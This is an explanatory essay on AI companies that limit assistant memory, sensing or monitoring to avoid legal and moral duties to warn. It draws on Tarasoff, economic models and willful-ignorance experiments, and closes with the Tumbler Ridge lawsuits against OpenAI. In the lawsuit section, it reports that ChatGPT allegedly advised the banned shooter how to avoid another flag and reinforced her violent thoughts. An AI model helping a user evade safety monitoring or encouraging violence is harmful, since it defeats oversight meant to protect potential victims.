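# Withholding memory or sensing from AI assistants to avoid legal and moral duties

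## Which duties depend on what an assistant can remember or notice?

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Many assistants now keep notes on earlier conversations, and some can listen through a microphone or send a message unprompted. These features make an assistant more useful, but they can also alert the company behind it that somebody is in danger. People who know of a danger tend to have greater legal and moral duties than people who don't. A company can therefore prevent some duties from arising by leaving such a feature out or switching it off, which can be called capability avoidance.

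Both the developer, which builds the model or assistant, and the deployer, which offers it to users, may face the choice. OpenAI is both when it runs ChatGPT for the public, while a firm that gives its staff a ChatGPT workspace is only a deployer. Deployers can control memory in some products. OpenAI says that a workspace owner in the business version of ChatGPT can turn memory off for everyone, which deletes members' saved memories.

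### What the assistant can use and what the company holds

"Memory" is a loose word for several different things, and a good deal of confusion about duties comes from running them together.

The text of the current conversation is the simplest kind of memory. Loomba and Leong explain in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (2026) that chatting almost never changes the underlying model. The application sends the model the conversation so far, or a summary of it, with each new message. What the user typed ten minutes ago is therefore usually available, though models can overlook details in the middle of a long text.

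Persistent memory carries information from one conversation into later ones. The application saves a profile, a summary or a searchable record, then retrieves whatever looks relevant and gives it to the model. In Loomba and Leong's example, a user asks for dinner recommendations without mentioning a gluten allergy, and the assistant retrieves an old note about it. They compare the process to rereading notes. OpenAI warns in *Memory in ChatGPT* that the feature does not keep every detail of every conversation.

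Provider logs are the records of conversations that the company keeps, whether or not the assistant can use them. Turning off memory in ChatGPT does not delete a user's past chats, and the software may build new memories from them if she turns it on again. OpenAI may hold logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* describes a similar delay for deleted conversations, which leave the user's history at once and the company's back-end storage within 30 days. Under rules from 2024, when Anthropic's safety software flagged a prompt, the company kept the prompt for up to two years and the software's scores for seven.

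So an assistant may not remember a conversation that its company still has on record. For example, it could truthfully tell a user in May that it has no record of their talk in March, even though the company kept one.

Monitoring is the review of conversations, by software or by people, to find signs of danger or misuse. A company can keep logs without reviewing them. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems scan content and behavior on ChatGPT, and trained staff read what the systems flag, along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. Staff investigate the more serious cases further, and the company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026 (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). This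 figure shows that monitoring leads to action, but it shows very little about how much danger monitoring catches, because OpenAI did not give the number of users or conversations behind it.

People at a company may also read chats for reasons unrelated to safety. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* describes contractors who grade anonymized conversations for quality, reportedly with a summary of the user's memories attached.

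One recent ChatGPT feature is partly memory and partly monitoring. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger. A specially trained model writes the notes, and ChatGPT can use them in a later conversation. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and separates them from the memory that personalizes answers. Turning memory off does not disable what the company calls limited safety uses of context, which presumably include these notes. A user who turns memory off could therefore have an assistant that no longer uses her saved preferences but can still take into account that she talked about suicide last week.

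The notes appear to help. OpenAI tested its updates on sets of conversations where the danger became clear only across several chats. Safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI designed these tests itself around hard cases, and they do not measure how often the notes matter in everyday use. They do show that a company can build memory for safety without also building it for convenience.

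### Sensing and proactive features

Sensing gives an assistant information beyond typed messages, through a microphone, a camera or a health tracker. An assistant that only reads text learns of a fall when the user reports it, while one with access to a watch's motion sensor might detect the fall directly, along with much that the wearer never meant to share.

Most assistants wait for the user to write, but a proactive feature lets an assistant start a conversation, send a reminder or raise an alarm unasked. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one such feature, an optional service that lets an adult name a friend, relative or caregiver whom the company may alert if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect signs of serious trouble. The company could not send these alerts without monitoring for such signs.

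Different duties depend on different features. A duty to warn is an obligation to alert a person at risk, or someone who can protect that person. To meet it, a company needs some notice of the danger and a way to reach one of them. A follow-up duty is an obligation to check later on a risk or problem already noticed. It also requires some lasting record of the concern, and often requires the assistant to speak first, because the user may never raise the subject again.

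### Why the law usually lets bystanders walk on

The law does not impose either duty by default. The common law, which judges in England, the United States and elsewhere have developed case by case, generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger. A strong swimmer with a rope at hand who watches a stranger drown usually owes the family nothing. Most people find this repugnant. Defenders of the rule distinguish causing harm from failing to prevent it. They also argue that if fifty people stood on the beach, a court would struggle to say which of them should have thrown the rope. A company might still have a moral duty to give a user a warning that no court would order it to give.

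The rule protects only bystanders. People whose own conduct endangers others, including by giving careless advice, owe them ordinary care.

Even a bystander may have to act if they have a special relationship with the person in danger or with the person who poses the danger. The law recognizes some relationships, such as those between a hospital and its patient or a school and its pupils, as close enough to create a duty to protect. In the best-known American case on the duty to warn, the court based its decision on a relationship with the person who posed the danger.

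### The Tarasoff case

In the summer of 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a hospital of the University of California at Berkeley, told a psychologist there, Lawrence Moore, that he planned to kill a young woman when she returned from a summer in Brazil. Poddar did not name her, but Moore could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar needed to be confined for observation, and Moore asked the campus police for help, first orally and then by letter. Officers detained Poddar, judged him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return the letter, ordered all copies and Moore's therapy notes destroyed, and directed that nobody try to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded Tarasoff's brother to share an apartment near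 her home, and on October 27, shortly after she returned, Poddar killed her.

Tarasoff's parents sued the university, the therapists and the police. The trial court dismissed the case before any facts had been proved, so the Supreme Court of California worked from the facts the parents alleged. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), it let the claim over the failure to warn go forward against the therapists and the university. The court held that the relationship between therapist and patient was enough to create a duty toward the patient's intended victim, even though she was not a patient herself. The duty arises when a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person. Reasonable care might then mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step.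 The claim against the police failed because the officers had no special relationship with either the patient or the victim.

The therapists' side raised two main objections. The first was that psychiatrists are wrong more often than right when they predict violence. The court answered that it required only the skill normal in the profession, and that saving lives justified some unnecessary warnings. The second was that patients will not speak freely if their therapist might repeat what they say. The majority held that confidentiality must give way when the public is in danger.

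Three of the seven judges disagreed with some or all of this. Justice Clark, joined by one colleague, thought that frightened patients would avoid treatment and that the new duty would increase violence overall. Justice Mosk's objection was narrower and bears more directly on assistants. Moore had predicted the killing, so the court could have decided the case without the words "should have determined". Mosk thought the majority's rule led into "the wonderland of clairvoyance", and he would have removed those words and tied the duty to actual predictions.

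The shredded notes played no part in the court's reasoning on the duty to warn. Moore and Powelson knew what Poddar had said whether or not a file recorded it, but an assistant whose stored record is gone has no other memory of what was said.

American states have since adopted different rules. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit them to break confidentiality without requiring it, and four with no rule either way. Such counts are inexact. Johnson, Persad and Sisti (2014), in *The Tarasoff Rule*, compare a 2012 survey that found 33 states with a mandatory duty and a 2002 survey that found 27. Much of the gap comes from states like Alabama and Georgia, where courts had indicated only that they would follow *Tarasoff* if a suitable case arose. States also change their rules, as New York did in 2013 when it moved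 from a permissive rule to a mandatory one, according to NCSL, the association of American state legislatures. Most states with a duty require an identifiable victim and an imminent threat.

Under California's present statute, which FindLaw reproduces, a psychotherapist is liable for failing to predict or prevent a patient's violence only if the patient communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. The legislature passed it to limit liability under *Tarasoff*, according to the notes in Justia's copy of the state's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 503A. Psychotherapist’s Duty to Protect Intended Victim From Patient’s Threat*. California is now much closer to the dissent on the point that troubled Mosk. Johnson and colleagues report that Utah's supreme court, by contrast, read its state's statute to cover therapists who should have known of a threat as well as those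 who did know.

Whether a company that runs an assistant has a special relationship with its users is largely unresolved. Lior argues that courts could extend the duty to AI companies, and that this might even be easier than it was for therapists because confidentiality norms are weaker for software. But Lior concedes that staff who review chats may lack the expertise to predict violence, which even trained clinicians cannot do reliably, and that users who talk about violence often don't name a victim to warn.

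### Two ways of knowing

The disagreement between Mosk and the majority depends on the distinction between actual and constructive knowledge, which recurs throughout this subject. Actual knowledge is what a person or company knows, while constructive knowledge is what the law treats them as knowing because reasonable care would have revealed it. A shopkeeper who sees a puddle on the floor has actual knowledge of it, but one who has not looked at the floor all day may have constructive knowledge of it and may be just as liable when a customer slips.

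Some rules impose a duty only on those with actual knowledge, and these can be described as knowledge-triggered. California's therapist statute comes close, since it waits for the patient to communicate a threat. Under such a rule it matters a great deal whether anything ever brought the danger to the company's attention. Under a "should have known" rule it matters less, because a court can ask why the company did not find out. (Willful blindness, the deliberate avoidance of a fact one already suspects, may count as knowledge even under the stricter kind of rule.)

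The distinction is hard to apply to a company with millions of stored chats. If a trained reviewer reads a flagged conversation and sees a threat, the company knows about it in any ordinary sense. If nobody has read the conversation, the company could have found the threat by looking, but reasonable care probably doesn't require it to look through everyone's conversations. A chat that software has flagged but no person has opened falls between these two cases, and lawsuits against chatbot companies have begun to raise this issue.

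### The woman with the blood thinner

Much of what an assistant might usefully remember is more mundane than a threat of murder. Suppose that in March a user tells an assistant that she takes a blood thinner, a drug that slows clotting. In May, in a new conversation, she asks which painkiller to buy for a sore back. She does not mention the blood thinner again, perhaps because she thinks she already has. Ibuprofen is an obvious suggestion, but it can cause serious bleeding in someone on a blood thinner. The assistant can take her blood thinner into account only if it remembers what she said in March.

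- Memory is on. The application retrieves the note from March, and the assistant steers her away from ibuprofen.
- She has turned memory off, because she does not want software drawing on her medical history. The assistant has only the question from May to go on, and it may well suggest ibuprofen.
- The company has removed memory from the product, after its lawyers said that remembering such things would create a duty to warn. Again the assistant has only the question from May.

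Her risk of bleeding is the same whether she switched memory off or the company removed it, but the reasons are very different. If she switched it off, she accepted some danger in exchange for privacy, and that choice seems to be hers to make. If the company removed it on legal advice, it reduced its own legal risk and left her with the danger, probably without her learning why. No one could tell from the May conversation which had happened. The evidence would be in the lawyers' memo, and a company with such a memo could still tell the public that it had acted to protect privacy.

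In both cases, the provider's logs may still contain the March conversation. Companies now monitor conversations for threats and crises, so they would probably not find a remark about a prescription. OpenAI's safety summaries would not help her either, because they currently cover only self-harm and harm to others.

Her case also differs somewhat from that of the stranger drowning off the beach, because the assistant answered her question. Part of the legal issue is therefore whether the answer was careless, and even an assistant with no memory could ask, as a pharmacist would, what other medicines she takes. Her case would be a clearer failure to rescue if she never asked about painkillers and just bought ibuprofen in May. In that case, the assistant could have warned her only in March, or later in a message she hadn't asked for.

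The motive for limiting a real product's memory is seldom as clear as in the lawyers' memo. In its workspaces for healthcare, OpenAI leaves its newer form of memory off by default and tells customers not to enter patients' health information when using it, because the feature isn't covered by the contract that governs such information under American health-privacy law. OpenAI therefore has a legal reason, unrelated to avoiding a duty to warn, for its assistant to remember less in a setting where forgetting a prescription could be especially harmful.

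## Why might a company prefer not to know?

In the blood-thinner example, the lawyers advised the company to remove memory because they expected that remembering would create a duty. Their reasoning applies to monitoring too.

A company that reviews conversations will discover that some users are in danger and that others may be planning to hurt someone. Under a knowledge-triggered rule, each discovery gives the company a new duty, and it has to judge how serious the danger is and decide whom to contact. If it warns nobody, or warns too late, a court will be able to see from its records what it knew and when. If it never looks, its users are in at least as much danger, but it is much harder to prove that the company knew about it. The company also earns very little from a good warning, because most of the benefit goes to the person who was in danger.

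An executive could follow this reasoning without being callous. Someone who would immediately help a suicidal user after reading their messages might still refuse to fund a system that would find a thousand such users.

A company can avoid legal duties through ignorance more easily than it can avoid moral ones. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, argues that people have "obligations of inquiry": they ought to find out a fact if doing so is easy and would help a well-meaning person act better. On this view, a company that could easily find users in danger but chooses not to look has already failed in a moral duty.

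### Lior's warning and reply

In the article that argued for extending the *Tarasoff* duty to AI companies, Lior warned that an overbroad version might create a "perverse incentive for companies to avoid monitoring entirely", since a company that knows nothing might have no duty to act. A month later, Lior (2026) repeated the warning for the general readers of The Conversation in *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* and connected it to scale. A therapist sees dozens of patients, while an AI platform may have hundreds of millions of users, so a duty to act on every worrying conversation would be far heavier for the platform.

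Both articles discuss a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had suspended the killer's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over disturbing conversations and decided, after internal discussion, not to tell the police. Lior regards this as a relatively straightforward case for a duty because software had flagged the content and people had reviewed it. A cautious lawyer at another company might instead conclude that the evidence against OpenAI exists because OpenAI checked the conversations.

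Lior replies that courts would probably reject willful blindness as an excuse, given clear evidence that serious harm already occurs on these platforms, but cites no decision in which a court has done so with an AI company. A company with a million users can be sure that some of them are in danger without suspecting that any particular user is, and this general awareness may not amount to the suspicion that willful blindness requires.

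Lior's other answer is to keep the duty narrow. In the version for The Conversation, the duty would arise only when an AI system flags a user's behavior and people then review it, and it could begin with the most serious and credible threats. A narrow duty would cost a company less, but it would still depend on human review, which the company controls. The company could keep its software, which might block a dangerous answer automatically, and stop paying people to read what the software flags.

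Lior also worries about the opposite reaction, that an overly broad duty might push companies to surveil their users. The two worries are compatible because they apply to different rules. A company has a reason to look less if it is liable only for dangers it knew about, but a reason to look more if it is liable for dangers it should have known about.

### An invented example

Some numbers help to show how far apart the interests of a company and of society can be. All of them are invented.

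Suppose an assistant has a million users, who would suffer 100 serious harms a year if nobody monitored their conversations. Each harm costs the victim the equivalent of $1 million. Monitoring costs the company $5 million a year, detects 60 of the 100 cases and prevents 30 of those. In the other 30, the company knew of the danger but the harm still happened, and courts make the company pay for 10 of them.

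For society, monitoring is a bargain:

30 harms prevented × $1 million − $5 million = a gain of $25 million

This sum leaves out the $10 million in damages because that money only moves from the company to the victims, but it is still a cost to the company. Under a knowledge-triggered rule, a company that monitors pays $5 million for the monitoring and $10 million in damages, for a total of $15 million. A company that doesn't monitor pays nothing, so it saves $15 million by making a choice that leaves society $25 million worse off. Monitoring reduces the number of people who suffer serious harm from 100 to 70, and 10 of those 70 receive compensation, whereas nobody does without it.

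Monitoring may also earn the company something, perhaps because business customers prefer an assistant that somebody is watching. The company will then monitor if

B > C + L

where B is the yearly revenue that depends on monitoring, C is the cost of monitoring ($5 million here) and L is what courts make the company pay for harms it detected but failed to prevent ($10 million here). If monitoring brings in $20 million, the company comes out $5 million ahead and keeps it. If it brings in $8 million, the company loses $7 million by monitoring and has a reason to stop.

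In this formula, liability is only part of the problem. Even if courts never made the company pay anything, so that L was zero, a company with no revenue from monitoring would still be $5 million better off without it. The knowledge-triggered rule changes the decision only when B is between $5 million and $15 million. Below that range, the company would not monitor even if it were immune from lawsuits, and above it, the company would monitor despite the risk of being sued.

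The same formula works for memory if B is the revenue from memory and remembering leads to the same costs. For a million users, $15 million comes to $1.25 per user per month. A popular memory feature could plausibly earn more than that by persuading people to subscribe or stay. A company in that position would keep the feature and accept the duties.

A company would withhold a feature such as memory only if it could not earn the revenue without taking on the duties. It might let its assistant remember a user's favorite restaurants and prescriptions while making sure that no person or software ever checks those memories for danger. The company would then earn the revenue without the duties, unless a court treated whatever the assistant remembers as something the company knows. OpenAI already keeps its safety summaries apart from the memory that personalizes answers, so the separation is technically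 possible. The incentive to avoid knowledge is therefore probably strongest for features that detect danger and earn nothing, and weakest for features that customers pay for.

How well the company responds to what it finds also matters. Monitoring is riskiest for a company that detects harms well but does little to prevent them. If the company prevented 55 of the 60 harms it detected, and courts still made it pay for a third of the rest, L would fall from $10 million to less than $2 million.

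The example leaves out some of the burdens on users. Monitoring intrudes on the privacy of a million people, most of whom are in no danger, and some of its alarms will be false. If users consider these burdens worse than a $25 million loss, society would be better off without monitoring, and the company would be right not to monitor, though for the wrong reason. The example also assumes a particular legal rule. If the law instead made the company pay for dangers it should have found, not looking would cost it money.

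### What economists have found about firms and tests

Economists studied a version of this problem decades before ChatGPT's release in 2022, asking when a firm would pay to find out how dangerous its products or activities are.

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) is an early treatment of this question. According to the summary in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014), it showed that strict liability gives firms the right incentive to become informed. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Knowing how dangerous its activity is lets the firm spend heavily on precautions if the danger is great and save the money if it is small. Because the firm bears the whole cost of both accidents and precautions, its savings from knowing more equal society's.

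Negligence is less predictable because a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and courts may or may not count a failure to investigate as a lack of care. Shavell compared rules under which courts judge only a firm's precautions with rules under which they also judge its decision to become informed, and concluded that the incentive to investigate depends on such differences. In another paper that year, Kaplow and Shavell argued that negligence can even make firms seek too much information, because a firm that meets the standard of care escapes liability.

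So liability does not generally discourage companies from learning about harms, and often encourages them to. The company in the invented example has a reason not to know because the rule makes it pay only for harms it knew about.

Insurance can make ignorance more attractive. Bajtelsmit and Thistle model people who don't know whether an accident they cause would do great or small damage. Finding out is a gamble, since bad news means higher premiums and more expensive precautions. Those who stay ignorant can buy insurance at a price that reflects the average risk. Bajtelsmit and Thistle find that risk-averse people may then prefer ignorance under either strict liability or negligence, even though information is free in the model. They note that the effect is limited because insurers usually renew policies every year and may raise the price for customers with a bad record. A large AI company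 is also probably less risk-averse than the people in the model.

Other economists studied rules closer to a duty to warn, which require firms to publish what they learn. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found, paradoxically, that when sellers can test the quality of their goods, "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose."

The explanation depends on how buyers interpret a seller's silence. If sellers may hide their results and testing is free, buyers will assume that a silent seller has tested and found something bad. Sellers with good results therefore publish them. That makes the remaining silent sellers look worse, so the best of those publish too, and so on until hardly any seller gains by staying silent. If the law requires sellers to publish whatever they find, buyers can infer that a law-abiding seller who says nothing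 hasn't tested. Sellers can then skip testing without buyers assuming that they are hiding a bad result.

Testing usually costs money, and Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, assume that the cost varies from firm to firm. In their basic model, firms are not liable for harm. Buyers know how dangerous products are on average but can't tell whether a given firm has investigated its own. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes good news and keeps bad news to itself. Buyers become only somewhat suspicious of silent firms, because many of them really don't know their products' risks, and buyers can't tell these firms from the ones withholding bad news.

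To see how this affects the value of a test, suppose (again with invented figures) that a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The firm would earn $25 million if buyers knew it was safe, $16 million if they assumed it was average and $9 million if they knew it was dangerous.

- If the firm must publish its results, testing gives it an even chance of $25 million or $9 million. The average is $17 million, only $1 million more than it would earn by not testing.
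- If it may stay silent, suspicious buyers leave a silent firm with perhaps $13 million. Testing now gives it an even chance of $25 million or $13 million, an average of $19 million. That is $6 million more than it would earn by not testing.

A firm whose test costs $3 million will run it only if the law lets the firm hide a bad result.

Polinsky and Shavell find that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Compulsory disclosure gives buyers everything that firms know, but firms learn more when disclosure is voluntary, although they then share only the favorable findings. They could not find a simple condition that determines which rule is better. The result was the same when they assumed that firms were liable for negligence. Under strict liability, the disclosure rule made no difference, because buyers who expect full compensation don't need to know the risk.

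They also point out that the conflict would vanish if a regulator could order firms to do the right amount of testing and publish the results. Regulators rarely know enough to do this well. For instance, American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one.

A duty to warn resembles compulsory disclosure, since a company that learns of a danger must then tell somebody. But the firms in these models have a reason to test voluntarily, because good results help them sell products. A company that reviews one user's conversations learns either that she is in trouble or that nothing is wrong, and neither finding helps it sell many subscriptions. Abolishing the duty to warn might therefore lead to little extra monitoring, since the company in the invented example would still have to find $5 million.

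The models fit better when a company is deciding whether to study its assistant as a whole, for example by measuring how often it makes users' delusions worse. The company could advertise a good result, but publishing a bad one would hurt it, and having a bad one on file would perhaps hurt it more if someone sued.

### Experiments on chosen ignorance

The economic models assume that firms make calculated decisions. Psychologists and experimental economists have tested whether people actually avoid facts that would oblige them to behave better.

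The best-known experiment is in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). One participant, the "dictator", chose how much money they and an anonymous stranger would receive. Option A gave the dictator $6 and the stranger $1, while option B gave each of them $5. When dictators could see both people's payoffs, 74% gave up a dollar and chose B.

Other dictators played a version that hid some of the information. They still received $6 from A and $5 from B, but they did not know what the stranger would receive. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or reversed, and if they were reversed, A was better for both players. The dictator could find out for free by clicking a button. Spiekermann reports that 44% did not click, and that 86% of those took the $6. In the games where A was worse for the stranger, the proportion of fair choices fell to 37%,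 half of what it had been.

People who cared only about how the money was divided would have clicked to see the information, since it was free and might have changed their minds. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people behave fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

One objection is that clicking takes a little effort and that people often leave things as they are. *Exploiting moral wiggle room: Illusory preference for fairness? A comment* (Larson and Capra, 2009) tested this by replacing the button with two folders, so that looking and not looking took the same effort. Even the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. About half of the dictators still chose not to look, and fair choices fell from 78% to 22%. Only 54 students took part, and half of them were recipients, so these percentages are based on very few people.

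*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of experiments of this type, covered 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. It found that 40% of people avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic behavior was 15.6 percentage points lower when people could avoid this information than when they received it automatically, which is less than half the drop in the original experiment. But *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors*, which tested for the effect online with gifts to charity, found no evidence of willful ignorance.

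People's motives are also in dispute. Vu and colleagues read their results as consistent with a search for excuses. But anyone who doesn't look has no good reason to turn down the extra dollar, so a participant who skips the button out of boredom will behave exactly like one who skips it to have an excuse.

tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tried to tell these people apart. They had 878 online participants make several decisions over ten days. When participants divided money between themselves and a charity, 22.5% chose not to look at the charity's share, and the chance to stay ignorant raised selfish choices by 12 percentage points. But almost as many, 20.4%, did not look when they were dividing money between two charities and had nothing to gain. Even when one option was simply better,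 13.5% still didn't bother to find out which.

Tho Pesch and colleagues compared each person's decisions to estimate how many of those who ignored the charity's share were looking for an excuse. About 21% closely fitted that pattern, looking when their own money was not at stake and giving generously when they could not avoid the facts. A third ignored information in every setting, which suggests inattention. Another 19% seemed to dislike making trade-offs. These proportions are rough, because the researchers inferred motives from patterns of choice and less generous participants were more likely to drop out. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that everyone who fails to look is avoiding the facts. Similarly, a team at a company may leave out monitoring because nobody thought of it.

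### From students to companies

The dictator-game experiments support one part of the argument, that ordinary people sometimes decline free information when having it would make selfishness uncomfortable. They are much weaker evidence of what an AI company would do.

One difference is that a company does not feel the same discomfort as the people in the experiments. *What's moral wiggle room?* (Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the effect works through a person's expected guilt, fear of looking bad and sense of what others consider acceptable. A company has a reputation to protect but cannot feel guilty, although its staff can. Nobody in the experiments could be sued, so they do not test the L in the formula, which is the main reason for a company to avoid knowledge. A company facing millions of dollars in damages might value ignorance far more than a student with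 a dollar at stake, or it might value it less, because journalists, regulators and its own employees can find out that it chose not to look.

The button was also unrealistically good, because it was free and always accurate, and a dictator who pressed it could be certain of helping. Monitoring is expensive and makes mistakes, and in the invented example it prevents only half of the harms it detects. A company might reject monitoring for any of these reasons without wanting to be ignorant.

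Finally, the dictators decided alone. Spiekermann suggests that convenient ignorance is easier to keep up in a group, because biased beliefs last longer when everyone shares them. In *Juggling ambiguity in sustained ignoring work*, Essén and Alvesson (2026) cite related research on people at work who keep themselves or others from knowing things to avoid liability, damaged relationships or anxiety.

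A company can also end up ignorant without anyone intending it. A lawyer might advise against keeping certain records, an engineer might later cut a monitoring system to save money, and a manager might approve the product without hearing about either decision. Each could give an honest and fairly innocent account of what they did.

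## What have the lawsuits taught companies about monitoring?

By late 2026, a company deciding whether to monitor conversations could consult dozens of lawsuits as well as economic models. People have sued over suicides, shootings and stalking that followed long exchanges with chatbots, and in several cases the plaintiffs say the company's software had already detected the danger. The largest group of suits concerns the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

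### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter

In June 2025, OpenAI's software detected violent conversations on the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge. Staff reviewed the account to decide whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned her but did not call the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister that OpenAI had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" it required for a police referral.

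OpenAI admits all of this, but the two sides disagree about what the reviewers advised. The plaintiffs say that two employees who read the account thought Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). Some plaintiffs add that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled the safety staff. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies that public relations affected the original decision and says that Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, had no part in it (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). His quoted remarks do not address whether the reviewers recommended contacting the authorities.

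A court may care a good deal about whether OpenAI's reviewers saw a credible threat. If they didn't, OpenAI made a terribly wrong prediction, as even careful professionals sometimes do. If they did and their superiors overruled them, the case looks more like *Tarasoff*, in which a superior overrode the psychologist who had predicted the danger.

Van Rootselaar opened a second account after the ban. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but O'Leary writes that the company found this account only after the shooter's name became public. Global News cites reporting by the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT advised her how to avoid another flag when she was using the second account.

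On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town. "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement," he wrote in a letter quoted in NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). In the apology, he did not concede that the law required OpenAI to make a report.

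### How the plaintiffs use the flag

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in San Francisco that same month. Thirty more people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued in September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province and the local school district then also sued, and by mid-November there were 41 suits.

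To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must usually persuade a court that the defendant could have foreseen the harm. Experts often dispute this point. Here the plaintiffs can point to OpenAI's own software, which they say flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" eight months before the shooting. They can add that people then read the conversations and decided they justified a ban.

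The plaintiffs also use OpenAI's records to counter its privacy argument. British Columbia argues that the company already had a name, an email address and a rough location for both accounts. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* notes that OpenAI's privacy policy for Canadian users allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public. That permission weakens the privacy argument but does not create a duty to call the police.

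Flagging messages has also caused OpenAI trouble outside the courtroom. Osman's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (2026) reports that in March, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked the company to reconsider whether the police should see each message it had flagged in the past year. He could not have made that request of a company that flagged nothing. British Columbia's privacy commissioner, meanwhile, has ordered OpenAI to produce documents about its policies and its applications' interactions with Van Rootselaar. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI is challenging the order in court.

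### OpenAI's argument that it had no duty to warn

On November 18, 2026, OpenAI and Altman asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to dismiss all 41 suits. Their main argument on the failure to call the police is that they had no duty to warn anybody of impending violence. This argument does not depend on what OpenAI knew, because the common-law bystander rule covers even people who know of the danger.

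Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had tried to avoid that rule in an October filing. He relied on the *Tarasoff* duty and argued that ChatGPT had acted as a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law.

That is true, but it doesn't settle whether a court should extend the duty to a new kind of relationship. A harder problem for Stacey may be that California's current statute requires an identifiable victim. According to Infobae, OpenAI says none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that starting in November 2025, use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day to about three. The earlier conversations were reportedly about an attack on a real shopping mall. A therapist who had heard the same things might not have known whom to warn, but could still have called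 the police.

The plaintiffs also argue that the bystander rule does not protect OpenAI because ChatGPT accepted and reinforced Van Rootselaar's violent thoughts when it should have challenged them. OpenAI answers that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots as it covers books and video games. It also argues that ChatGPT is an online service, so the law on defective products does not apply. The free-speech defense seems better suited to complaints about ChatGPT's replies than to the complaint that staff read the account and did not call anyone.

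OpenAI also wants the cases moved to British Columbia. According to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), the company argues that the police officers, mental-health providers and school officials with evidence about the cause of the shooting are there, where a California court cannot subpoena them. The individual plaintiffs reply that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that under British Columbia's wrongful-death rules some families could recover little more than funeral costs. A move could therefore greatly reduce what OpenAI has to pay (the L in the earlier formula) without changing what it knew or did.

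Corley is due to hear this motion on December 17, along with a request by Dow Jones, publisher of The Wall Street Journal, to open the court's records. The hearing does not cover the motion to dismiss. If Corley sends the cases to Canada, a California court might never decide whether OpenAI owed these victims a warning.

### The order to unseal the chats

In the most recent decision, on December 3, Corley refused to keep most of the chat logs secret. OpenAI had cited the Canadian police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, an American law that restricts disclosure of users' electronic communications. Corley found that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, that nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest, and that OpenAI had not shown that the American law applies to ChatGPT. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release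 of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Corley allowed only narrow redactions, for material such as guidance on making weapons. The documents are due to become public on December 8.

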